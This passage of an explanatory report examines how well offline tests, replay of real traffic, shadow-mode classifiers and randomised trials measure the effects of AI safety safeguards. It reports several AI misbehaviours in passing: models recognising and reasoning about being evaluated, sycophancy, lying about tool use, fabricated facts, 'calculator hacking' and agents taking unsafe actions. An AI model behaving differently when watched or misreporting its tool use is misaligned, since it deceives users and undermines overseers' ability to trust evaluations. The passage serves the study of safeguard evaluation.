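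The relevant conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. In a million messages, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of those with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones. If 45 of the real cases got a bad reply and none of the harmless ones did, the failure rate among flagged messages would be 4.1%. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% instead, the failure rate would fall to 2.2%, which looks like a 48% improvement even though every reply is the same. Nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that this happened, but the company warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

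Finally, OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good reply, then used them both to train the model and to score it, on the tests and in real traffic. If the definitions are wrong somewhere, both sets of scores will be wrong in the same direction and still agree. Clinicians' reviews of the replies are a partial check. The clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These reductions are smaller than the automated tests showed, but the clinicians were comparing the update with the older GPT-4o. Evaluations from outside the company would be a better check. In February 2026, the first independent evaluation of a different product, a consumer tool for health guidance, found serious problems with its suicide-crisis safeguards, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

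And all of these figures describe replies, not harm to users.

### Format, software and tools

Test results can also change when the prompts stay much the same but the conditions around them change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* collected 60,112 scored answers from six models in four set-ups. Its largest effect was a 7.3-point fall in safety scores under one scaffold. The paper traced much of this fall to the scaffold splitting up multiple-choice questions and usually leaving out the answer options before passing the pieces on, so the model treated them as open questions.

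In a follow-up experiment, switching from multiple-choice to open questions raised scores by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The study scored the two formats differently, so these increases reflect the whole testing procedure and don't show that the models became safer. The averages also hid large differences between models. On identical sycophancy questions, the scaffold that dropped the answer options lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

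The safer of two models on written answers can be the less safe one when both can use tools. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested four models on written answers and on scenarios in which the model could take actions such as moving money or changing files. GPT-5.3 failed on 9.4% of written answers, compared with 17.0% for GPT-5.2, but it took unsafe actions in 16.8% of the scenarios, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2.

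This result calls for caution, partly because the researchers were evaluating their own company's product. GPT-5.2 also returned too few usable answers in two of the six subject areas, but the reversal doesn't depend on those areas, since GPT-5.3 had the lower failure rate in the other four. A more serious problem is that the text score covered eight qualities, including transparency and inclusivity, so it measured much besides safety. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.3 may simply use tools more readily, because OpenAI designed it for coding tasks that require them.

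The same study tested a safeguard that checks the model's text before letting it act. The safeguard reduced unsafe actions from 8.0% to 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only from 16.8% to 14.0% for GPT-5.3. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's tendency to state a refusal in its text when it is also going to refuse to act. A developer who had tested the safeguard only on Claude would have overestimated its effect on GPT-5.3.

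Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, reported a similar problem with the choice of test environment. They tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an AI agent's action before the agent takes it, and block the action if it looks dangerous. The tests used four models in two simulated environments, one with digital office work and one with household tasks. The table gives the safety score in each environment with and without the guardrail.

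| Model | Office work | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 to 85.1 | 23.0 to 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 to 72.2 | 20.4 to 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 to 74.5 | 28.3 to 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 to 78.3 | 27.5 to 26.0 |

The guardrail helped all four models with office work but only one with household tasks. The two scores aren't equivalent, because the household score counts only tasks that the model finished safely. With the guardrail on, GLM-5.3-Flash finished fewer tasks, but that accounts for at most 4.5 points of its 7.1-point drop.

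Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the safety gains remained when they corrupted the guardrail's predictions. Perhaps being stopped and told to reconsider is enough to make an agent more careful, regardless of the warning's content. If so, the guardrail works partly for a reason its designers didn't intend, which makes it harder to predict where else it will work.

These studies all compare tests with other tests, and none measured what happened in deployment, so they can't show that offline scores fail to predict it. They do show that a safeguard can look helpful in one reasonable test and harmful in another. At most one of those two tests can be right about the direction of the effect in a given deployment, and the scores alone don't show which.

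### Models that recognise a test

More worryingly, models may behave differently in tests because they can tell they are being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. It seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

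This shows that the tests were easy to recognise, but not that GPT-5.2 behaved differently because it recognised them. The model's written reasoning is more suggestive. It explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in two groups of tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating, compared with 0.018% of real traffic.

Evidence from smaller models is mixed on whether models behave better when they know they are being watched, which would make them look too safe in tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 openly available models, with and without an added remark about the context. Compliance fell from 18.0% without a remark to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described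 the situation as real. Maybe either remark makes a request seem more serious.

In this experiment, the models were slightly safer when told that the situation was real, which doesn't support Nayan and colleagues' description of test results as an optimistic upper bound on safety. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it work that out. Some of what looks like evaluation awareness is only sensitivity to format. One Gemma model distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.676, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but its score fell to 0.508 on prompts that separated the format from the purpose.

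A model's ability to recognise tests biases the estimated effect of a safeguard only if it changes the difference between the versions with and without the safeguard. If both versions refuse 5 percentage points more often in tests, the estimate is still right. But safety training that uses exam-like prompts, for instance, might teach a model to refuse dangerous requests that look like exam questions, while having much less effect on how it responds to the same requests in ordinary conversation. The offline comparison would then show a large effect that mostly disappears in deployment.

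### Comparing test effects with deployment effects

The way to settle whether offline scores predict deployment is to collect many past safeguards and measure each one's effect twice. Let O be a safeguard's effect on the offline test and D its effect in deployment, ideally from a randomised trial. Then fit a line through all the safeguards:

D = α + βO + error

If α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, effects carry over in full on average. A β of 0.3 would still be useful, because developers could scale down their test results accordingly. The size of the errors matters just as much, because if they are large, the line may be right on average and still predict the next safeguard's effect poorly.

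Showing that an offline score predicts what happens in real use takes data from many safeguards. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a single experiment, almost any measure that the treatment changes can be rescaled to match the effect on the real outcome. If a safeguard cuts test failures by 60% and real incidents by 15%, dividing the first number by four makes them match exactly. The average length of the replies could be rescaled to match in the same way, provided the safeguard changed it.

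Comparing many users is no substitute for comparing many safeguards when testing whether a score predicts harm. People who get better-scoring replies may come to less harm because they were in milder distress, which may also have made them easier to reply to. Margueritte and colleagues warn that regressing outcomes on a surrogate, here the score, gives misleading answers when something else affects both.

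Companies face a similar problem when they test online products. They routinely run A/B tests, which are randomised trials of two versions of a live product, but these often end before the long-term outcome is known. Margueritte and colleagues note that researchers have used data from past experiments to search for short-term measures that predict long-term effects. An AI developer could likewise use data from past experiments to look for offline safety scores that predict what happens in real use.

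The figures published by Williams and colleagues allow a rough first attempt. Their main subject is a different method, which replays past conversations to a new model, but for comparison they also list results from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts. The list covers nine kinds of disallowed content across three successive model releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For each of the 27 combinations, it gives the failure rate on the test and the rate in real ChatGPT traffic, before and after the release. Here are four of them:

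| Release | Content | Test failures | Cases per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |

The tests predicted the direction of the change in 16 of the 27 cases. Three of the misses were for extremism, where the test failure rate was zero throughout and so could not indicate a direction. Other misses came with the release of GPT-5.2, for example, when test failures fell in all eight categories other than extremism, but the failure rate in real use fell in only five of them and rose in three.

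Williams and colleagues don't fit a line through these changes, but it is easy to do for the 23 combinations without a zero. Taking logarithms, so that a halving and a doubling count equally, gives:

ln(after/before in real use) = 0.11 + 0.33 × ln(after/before on the test)

The correlation is 0.59, so the tests are informative about real use. But the changes in real use were much smaller than the changes on the tests. When test failures halve, the fitted line predicts a fall of only 11% in real use. Individual predictions are also imprecise. For a new release that halves test failures, a rough 95% prediction range for the failure rate in real use runs from a third of the old rate to 2.4 times the old rate.

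Even these results depend heavily on one combination, sexual content involving minors in GPT-5.1. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.46 and the slope to 0.26. Random noise in the test scores also flattens the measured slope, so the true relationship could be closer than this.

For each content category, Williams and colleagues fitted a regression line relating the failure rate in tests to the failure rate in real use for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's failure rate in real use. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the replay method made better predictions in six of the nine categories.

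A bigger limitation is that the changes in real use come from before-and-after comparisons of entire models, which can't show what caused them. The rates often varied more within one model's lifetime than between one model and the next. Developers could learn more from randomised trials of individual safeguards, but they would have to include some with unimpressive test scores. If they only deploy safeguards that cut test failures by 80% or more, they won't find out whether one that cut them by 20% would have worked just as well.

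## What can be learned by running a safeguard on real traffic before it acts?

A developer can avoid some of the problems with test prompts by using real conversations. In replay, the developer feeds users' past conversations with an old model to a new model or safeguard and scores what it does. In shadow running, a safeguard classifies live conversations but does not act on the results. Neither method exposes users to the new system's effects, so it can't hurt them, but the developer also can't learn how they would have reacted.

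### How replay works

OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
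4. Freeze the instructions for the graders (language models that each look for one kind of misbehaviour) and count how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The last step sets replay apart from most safety testing. Unlike a score of 91% on a set of hard prompts, a forecast of 20 bad replies per 100,000 is a specific prediction about real use that can turn out to be wrong.

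The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments and temporary chats. It therefore misses some sensitive conversations, such as those about suicide that users chose to hold in temporary chats because of the subject.

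### How good the forecasts were

Replay did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them, and OpenAI's hard test prompts did so in seven. Replay's lead is much smaller if we exclude extremism, where the hard prompts never produced a failure. In the remaining ten cases, replay was right in nine and the hard prompts in seven.

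A developer also doesn't know in advance which changes will be large. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the hard prompts were right nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues list all 20 forecasts next to the rates for the previous model. The replay forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, while assuming that every rate would stay the same gives 0.87.

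The formal test gave a similar result. The researchers had predicted that replay would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). Those 11 included eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot and only three of the nine where it didn't. The table shows some of replay's successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

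| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted almost exactly that. But the average across behaviours depends heavily on a few common ones. Replay was less accurate on average than assuming unchanged rates, though it would have been more accurate if fabricated facts were excluded. Excluding lying about tools would have widened its shortfall.

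OpenAI's October 2025 update was meant to improve three areas: self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. In all three, someone who compared the forecast with the old model's actual rate would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The self-harm miss may well be chance, because GPT-5.2's rate rests on about ten cases, but the emotional reliance miss is too large to be chance.

The replay forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This happened about 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

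Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding a new behaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers ran the automatic search in step three retrospectively and found that it would have caught the behaviour before that release. So replay could reveal that the behaviour existed and still badly misestimate how common it was two releases later.

### In what sense the forecasts were blind

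OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21, so the team could not have tuned the April forecasts to fit them. But GPT-5.4 had been in public use for more than a month when the team registered them, so they were not pre-release forecasts.

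After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had made replay look better than it should have. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and they had miscalculated the estimates based on hard prompts. They published the test results for all three stages. A small p-value means replay's advantage is hard to explain by chance.

| Stage | p, against unchanged rates | p, against hard prompts |
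|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts after the pipeline update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI made before release didn't clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047, which looks like a narrow success, shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which account for nine of the 13 large changes, were retrospective from the start.

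This is still much more than developers usually disclose about their safety tests. Without the registered versions, readers would have seen only the last row.

### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because people's prompts have changed since the old conversations. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. In that run the model and the prompts match real use, so any remaining difference should come from the environment (or chance). The total error is the product of the two parts:

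actual / forecast = (actual / replay on new prompts) × (replay on new prompts / replay on old prompts)

The first ratio on the right is the environment error and the second is the prompt error. They can partly cancel when one is above 1 and the other below it.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this. If so, the next forecasts should be noticeably better, but the researchers haven't yet published any that show this for ChatGPT.

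Sampling from the last few weeks before a release may also reduce the prompt error, because rates drift during a model's lifetime. The study sampled from longer periods.

### Replaying with and without a safeguard

Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how whole models would behave. A developer could use it to estimate the effect of a single safeguard, by running the same openings through the system twice, once with the safeguard and once without, and changing nothing else. For opening i, let Rᵢ(1) be 1 if the reply with the safeguard is bad and 0 if it isn't, and let Rᵢ(0) be the same for the reply without it. The estimated effect is the average of the paired differences over n openings:

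(1/n) Σ [Rᵢ(1) − Rᵢ(0)]

This resembles the target effect, but the outcome is a reply rather than what happens to a person. As in any test on identical inputs, confounding isn't a problem.

In an invented example, the system gives 40 bad replies to 200,000 openings without the safeguard and 24 with it. The safeguard turned 20 bad replies into good ones and four good ones into bad ones, so the effect is 8 fewer bad replies per 100,000 openings. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 24 openings where the safeguard changed whether the reply was bad, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 13 fewer per 100,000. If the developer had used a separate sample of 200,000 openings for each version and got the same totals, the interval would have run from about 0 to 16 fewer.

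Models usually reply differently each time they get the same message, so a few of those 24 openings would probably have changed anyway. Running the unguarded system twice would show how many. Generating several replies to each opening and averaging the results would reduce the noise.

Pairing also helps with errors in the environment, because they affect both runs. In OpenAI's self-harm forecast, GPT-5.2's replayed rate was 6.2 and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 5.5, which correctly suggests a decrease. Comparing that forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate of 5.0 wrongly suggests an increase. Pairing doesn't remove every error, because if the environment hides 95% of some misbehaviour in both runs, the difference between them will also be 95% too small, even if the percentage reduction is right.

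The closest recent example is a simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat, because an agent edits files and sends requests to other systems, which an untested model shouldn't do for real. In their study of Codex, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They then asked a language-model judge to tell a simulated run from a real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past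 tool responses and read-only versions of network services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulated runs that look real to a judge might still have the wrong failure rate. OpenAI also checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own coding tasks to GPT-5.4, and its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

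### What replay leaves out

OpenAI's method generates one reply and stops. If a user has been talking to the old model about suicide for an hour, replay can show whether a new safeguard would improve the next reply, but not whether she would read it, argue with it or close the app. It also can't show whether the safeguard would have changed the conversation forty minutes earlier, in which case the later messages being replayed would never have existed. This second limitation matters most for emotional reliance, which tends to build up over many exchanges.

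OpenAI says that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the forecasts simple. It is weaker for safeguards that work by changing what people do, because later turns depend on the user's reply, and a simulated reply is only a guess about how a real user would react.

People may also use a new system differently. A model that is better at medical questions will get more of them, and a new tool will attract requests that don't appear in old conversations. Replay is mainly useful for studying fairly common failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its version to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

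Replaying real traffic gives the model much more realistic inputs than a typical offline test does, and the model is much less likely to treat them as a test. But the outcome measured is still a grader's verdict on a reply, not harm to a user.

### Shadow running

Shadow running suits safeguards that classify exchanges, such as filters. The filter runs on each live exchange and records whether it would have blocked that exchange, but the user still gets the usual reply. Because the traffic is current and the replies come from the real product, this mostly avoids the two kinds of error that affected OpenAI's forecasts.

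Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used this method for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a filter that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more capable classifier. The researchers ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The first stage passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

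An earlier version seemed to disrupt users more. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that that version raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this with the newer version's figure and calls the change an 87% drop.

That overstates the improvement. The 0.38 points came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and wasn't statistically significant. It also measures the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, while the 0.05% counts every flag, including any on requests that Claude would have refused anyway. In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues make a fairer comparison with their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's rate is about a third lower.

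Either way, these figures measure the burden on ordinary users. They don't measure how much harm the filter prevents, because the flag rate depends almost entirely on harmless traffic:

flag rate = (dangerous share × share of those caught) + (harmless share × share of those wrongly flagged)

Suppose one exchange in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. In ten million exchanges, a filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless traffic produces about 5,000 false alarms. It flags about 5,010 exchanges if it catches all ten real attempts and about 5,000 if it catches none, so the overall flag rate rounds to 0.05% either way.

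Reviewing the flagged exchanges would show how many were real attempts, but not how many attempts the filter missed among the other 99.95%. Anthropic therefore relied on paid attackers to find out what gets through. Even when a flag is correct, shadow mode doesn't show what the person would have done after a real refusal, such as rewording the request or trying another company's model.

The measure of burden is still useful, because a filter that annoys too many people won't stay switched on. The 0.05% is probably an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, since Anthropic's announcement describes it as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The burden may be heavier than average for some people, though. Cunningham and colleagues found that the first-stage filter, tested by itself, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other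 classifiers did. A biology teacher could have queries refused far more often than once in 2,000.

### Replay by outsiders

Companies keep their users' conversations private, so outside researchers can't check a replay study on the same data. They can use public conversations instead. The best-known collection is WildChat, which contains conversations from people who agreed to have their transcripts published in exchange for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024.

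Williams and colleagues tested how much accuracy forecasts lose when they use WildChat conversations instead of OpenAI's own recent traffic. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations to each of three GPT-5 models and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with the real rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's traffic. The WildChat forecasts also identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but a weak basis for a decision.

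The graders used the model's private reasoning to detect dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't read that either. Without it, the average error on those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic's classifiers provide a second check, from a different company, on how well WildChat predicts refusal rates in production. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations each. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. An outsider with only the public data would have concluded that the two refused equally often, although one refused at almost twice the rate of the other in production. The two systems guarded different Claude models, which may explain part of the gap.

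An outside group could still do a paired replay on WildChat with any model whose safeguards it can switch on and off, such as one it runs on its own computers. It would have to choose a fairly common problem, because at the rate of self-harm failures that OpenAI found in GPT-5.4, 100,000 conversations would contain about four failures.

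## What do trials with recruited people add?

Offline tests, replay and shadow running all measure what a system outputs. To find out what people do with the output, researchers can recruit volunteers, randomly assign each one an AI system or none, and measure the volunteers' own performance or wellbeing. Such trials have revealed large gaps between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it. But most of them test access to AI, and very few test a safeguard.

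### Testing access and testing a safeguard

Researchers often call these trials human uplift studies, because many of them ask how much AI raises people's ability to do something. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them. In 15 of the 16 studies they discussed, chance decided who got a language model and who had to do without one. These trials estimate the effect of access:

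E[Y(AI) − Y(no AI)]

In a trial of a safeguard, everyone gets the AI system, and chance decides whether the safeguard is on:

E[Y(AI with safeguard) − Y(AI without safeguard)]

A trial with three groups can estimate both how much a model helps people complete a dangerous task and how much of that help a safeguard removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people complete the task with only a search engine, 30% with an unguarded model and 15% with a guarded one. The unguarded model adds 20 percentage points, and the safeguard removes 15 of them. Without the search-engine group, researchers could still calculate the 15-point reduction, but they wouldn't know that 5 points of extra risk remain.

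Randomising the safeguard also makes blinding easier. In an access trial, people know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations can affect the result. Two versions of the same chatbot may look identical, so participants needn't know which one they have. But the difference in effect between two versions is usually smaller than that between having a chatbot and not having one, so the trial needs more people to detect it.

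Some experiments already vary how a model behaves. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic advice can change how people feel about their relationships. Researchers would be testing a safeguard if they ran that kind of experiment and randomly gave some people a model trained to flatter less.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an access trial run at Oxford with 1,298 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of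 three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

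Much of the loss happened during the conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss in accuracy came afterwards, when participants had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, at 38.7%.

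The team then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the participants, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. The difference between simulated and real users is a problem for anyone who wants to extend replay to several turns by simulating the user. If simulated patients describe their symptoms more fully than real ones do, a safeguard that makes the model ask follow-up questions will look unnecessary.

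The models in this trial are old, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario can convey, and has more reason to keep asking. So the gap is probably a different size in current products, but the trial shows that a gap can be very large without appearing in any test of the model alone.

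### The Active Site trial

Tests of dangerous knowledge raise a similar question. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). This could mean that a beginner with a chatbot can do laboratory work that used to take years of training, or only that the model is good at answering questions.

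*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that model the process of making a virus from a genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from three companies as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

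Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the fact. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Part of the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results may come from how people used the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

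The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The trial therefore measured how much an unguarded model helps, which is also the most that a filter could take away. It couldn't test a filter, because neither group had one. Adding a third group with the filter on would fix that in principle, but such a trial would need to be much larger. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

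n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With the usual threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. A trial would need about 670 people per group to detect a filter that halved the completion rate from 6.6% to 3.3%. A trial that counted the steps people completed would need fewer, but partial progress is a surrogate outcome, and a filter might slow people down without stopping those who would have finished.

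### An inconclusive result is not evidence of no effect

The Active Site trial was too small to show that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, is more informative. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

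The trial is still informative. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. A simple calculation from the results gives an interval of about −9 to +6 points for the gain, so a 15-point gain looks very unlikely. But the predicted ratio of the two rates, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval for that ratio. The forecasters were wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but could still be right about how much AI multiplies the chance of success. A policymaker worried about a large number of attackers would care more about the percentage points, though even a small percentage matters if the number of people trying is very large.

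To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to say beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check that the interval excludes anything that large. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends this method, called equivalence testing, for trials of dangerous capabilities. The Active Site trial's interval excludes a fivefold increase, which the paper uses as an example limit, but it doesn't exclude a doubling, so the trial can't show that the effect is negligible if a doubling would matter.

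A safeguard may work even if a trial finds no significant difference between a guarded and an unguarded model, and it may cause harm that didn't show up as a significant side effect.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Wellbeing is harder to measure than task completion, and the results are easier to misinterpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions for four weeks. Each condition paired one way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

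This trial is closer to a test of a safeguard than the Oxford or Active Site studies are, because everyone had a chatbot and its behavior was randomly assigned. It gives little support to using a cooler, more professional voice to guard against emotional dependence, which a company might well try. After adjustment for time spent, both voices were associated with less dependence than text, and the estimate for the engaging voice was, if anything, better than the estimate for the professional one.

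Participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study than at the start, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the change. They also found that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. They didn't randomise the amount of use, so this finding is observational even though the trial was randomised. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or people who are becoming lonelier may use a chatbot more.

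Adjusting for time spent can also bias the comparison between text and voice. People assigned to text used the chatbot for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, and people assigned to the engaging voice used it for 6.16. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with fairly typical voice users, who may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, even though the original groups were random. Comparing everyone assigned to the voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they used the chatbot, would estimate the effect of offering a voice without this bias.

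### The advice trial and its filter

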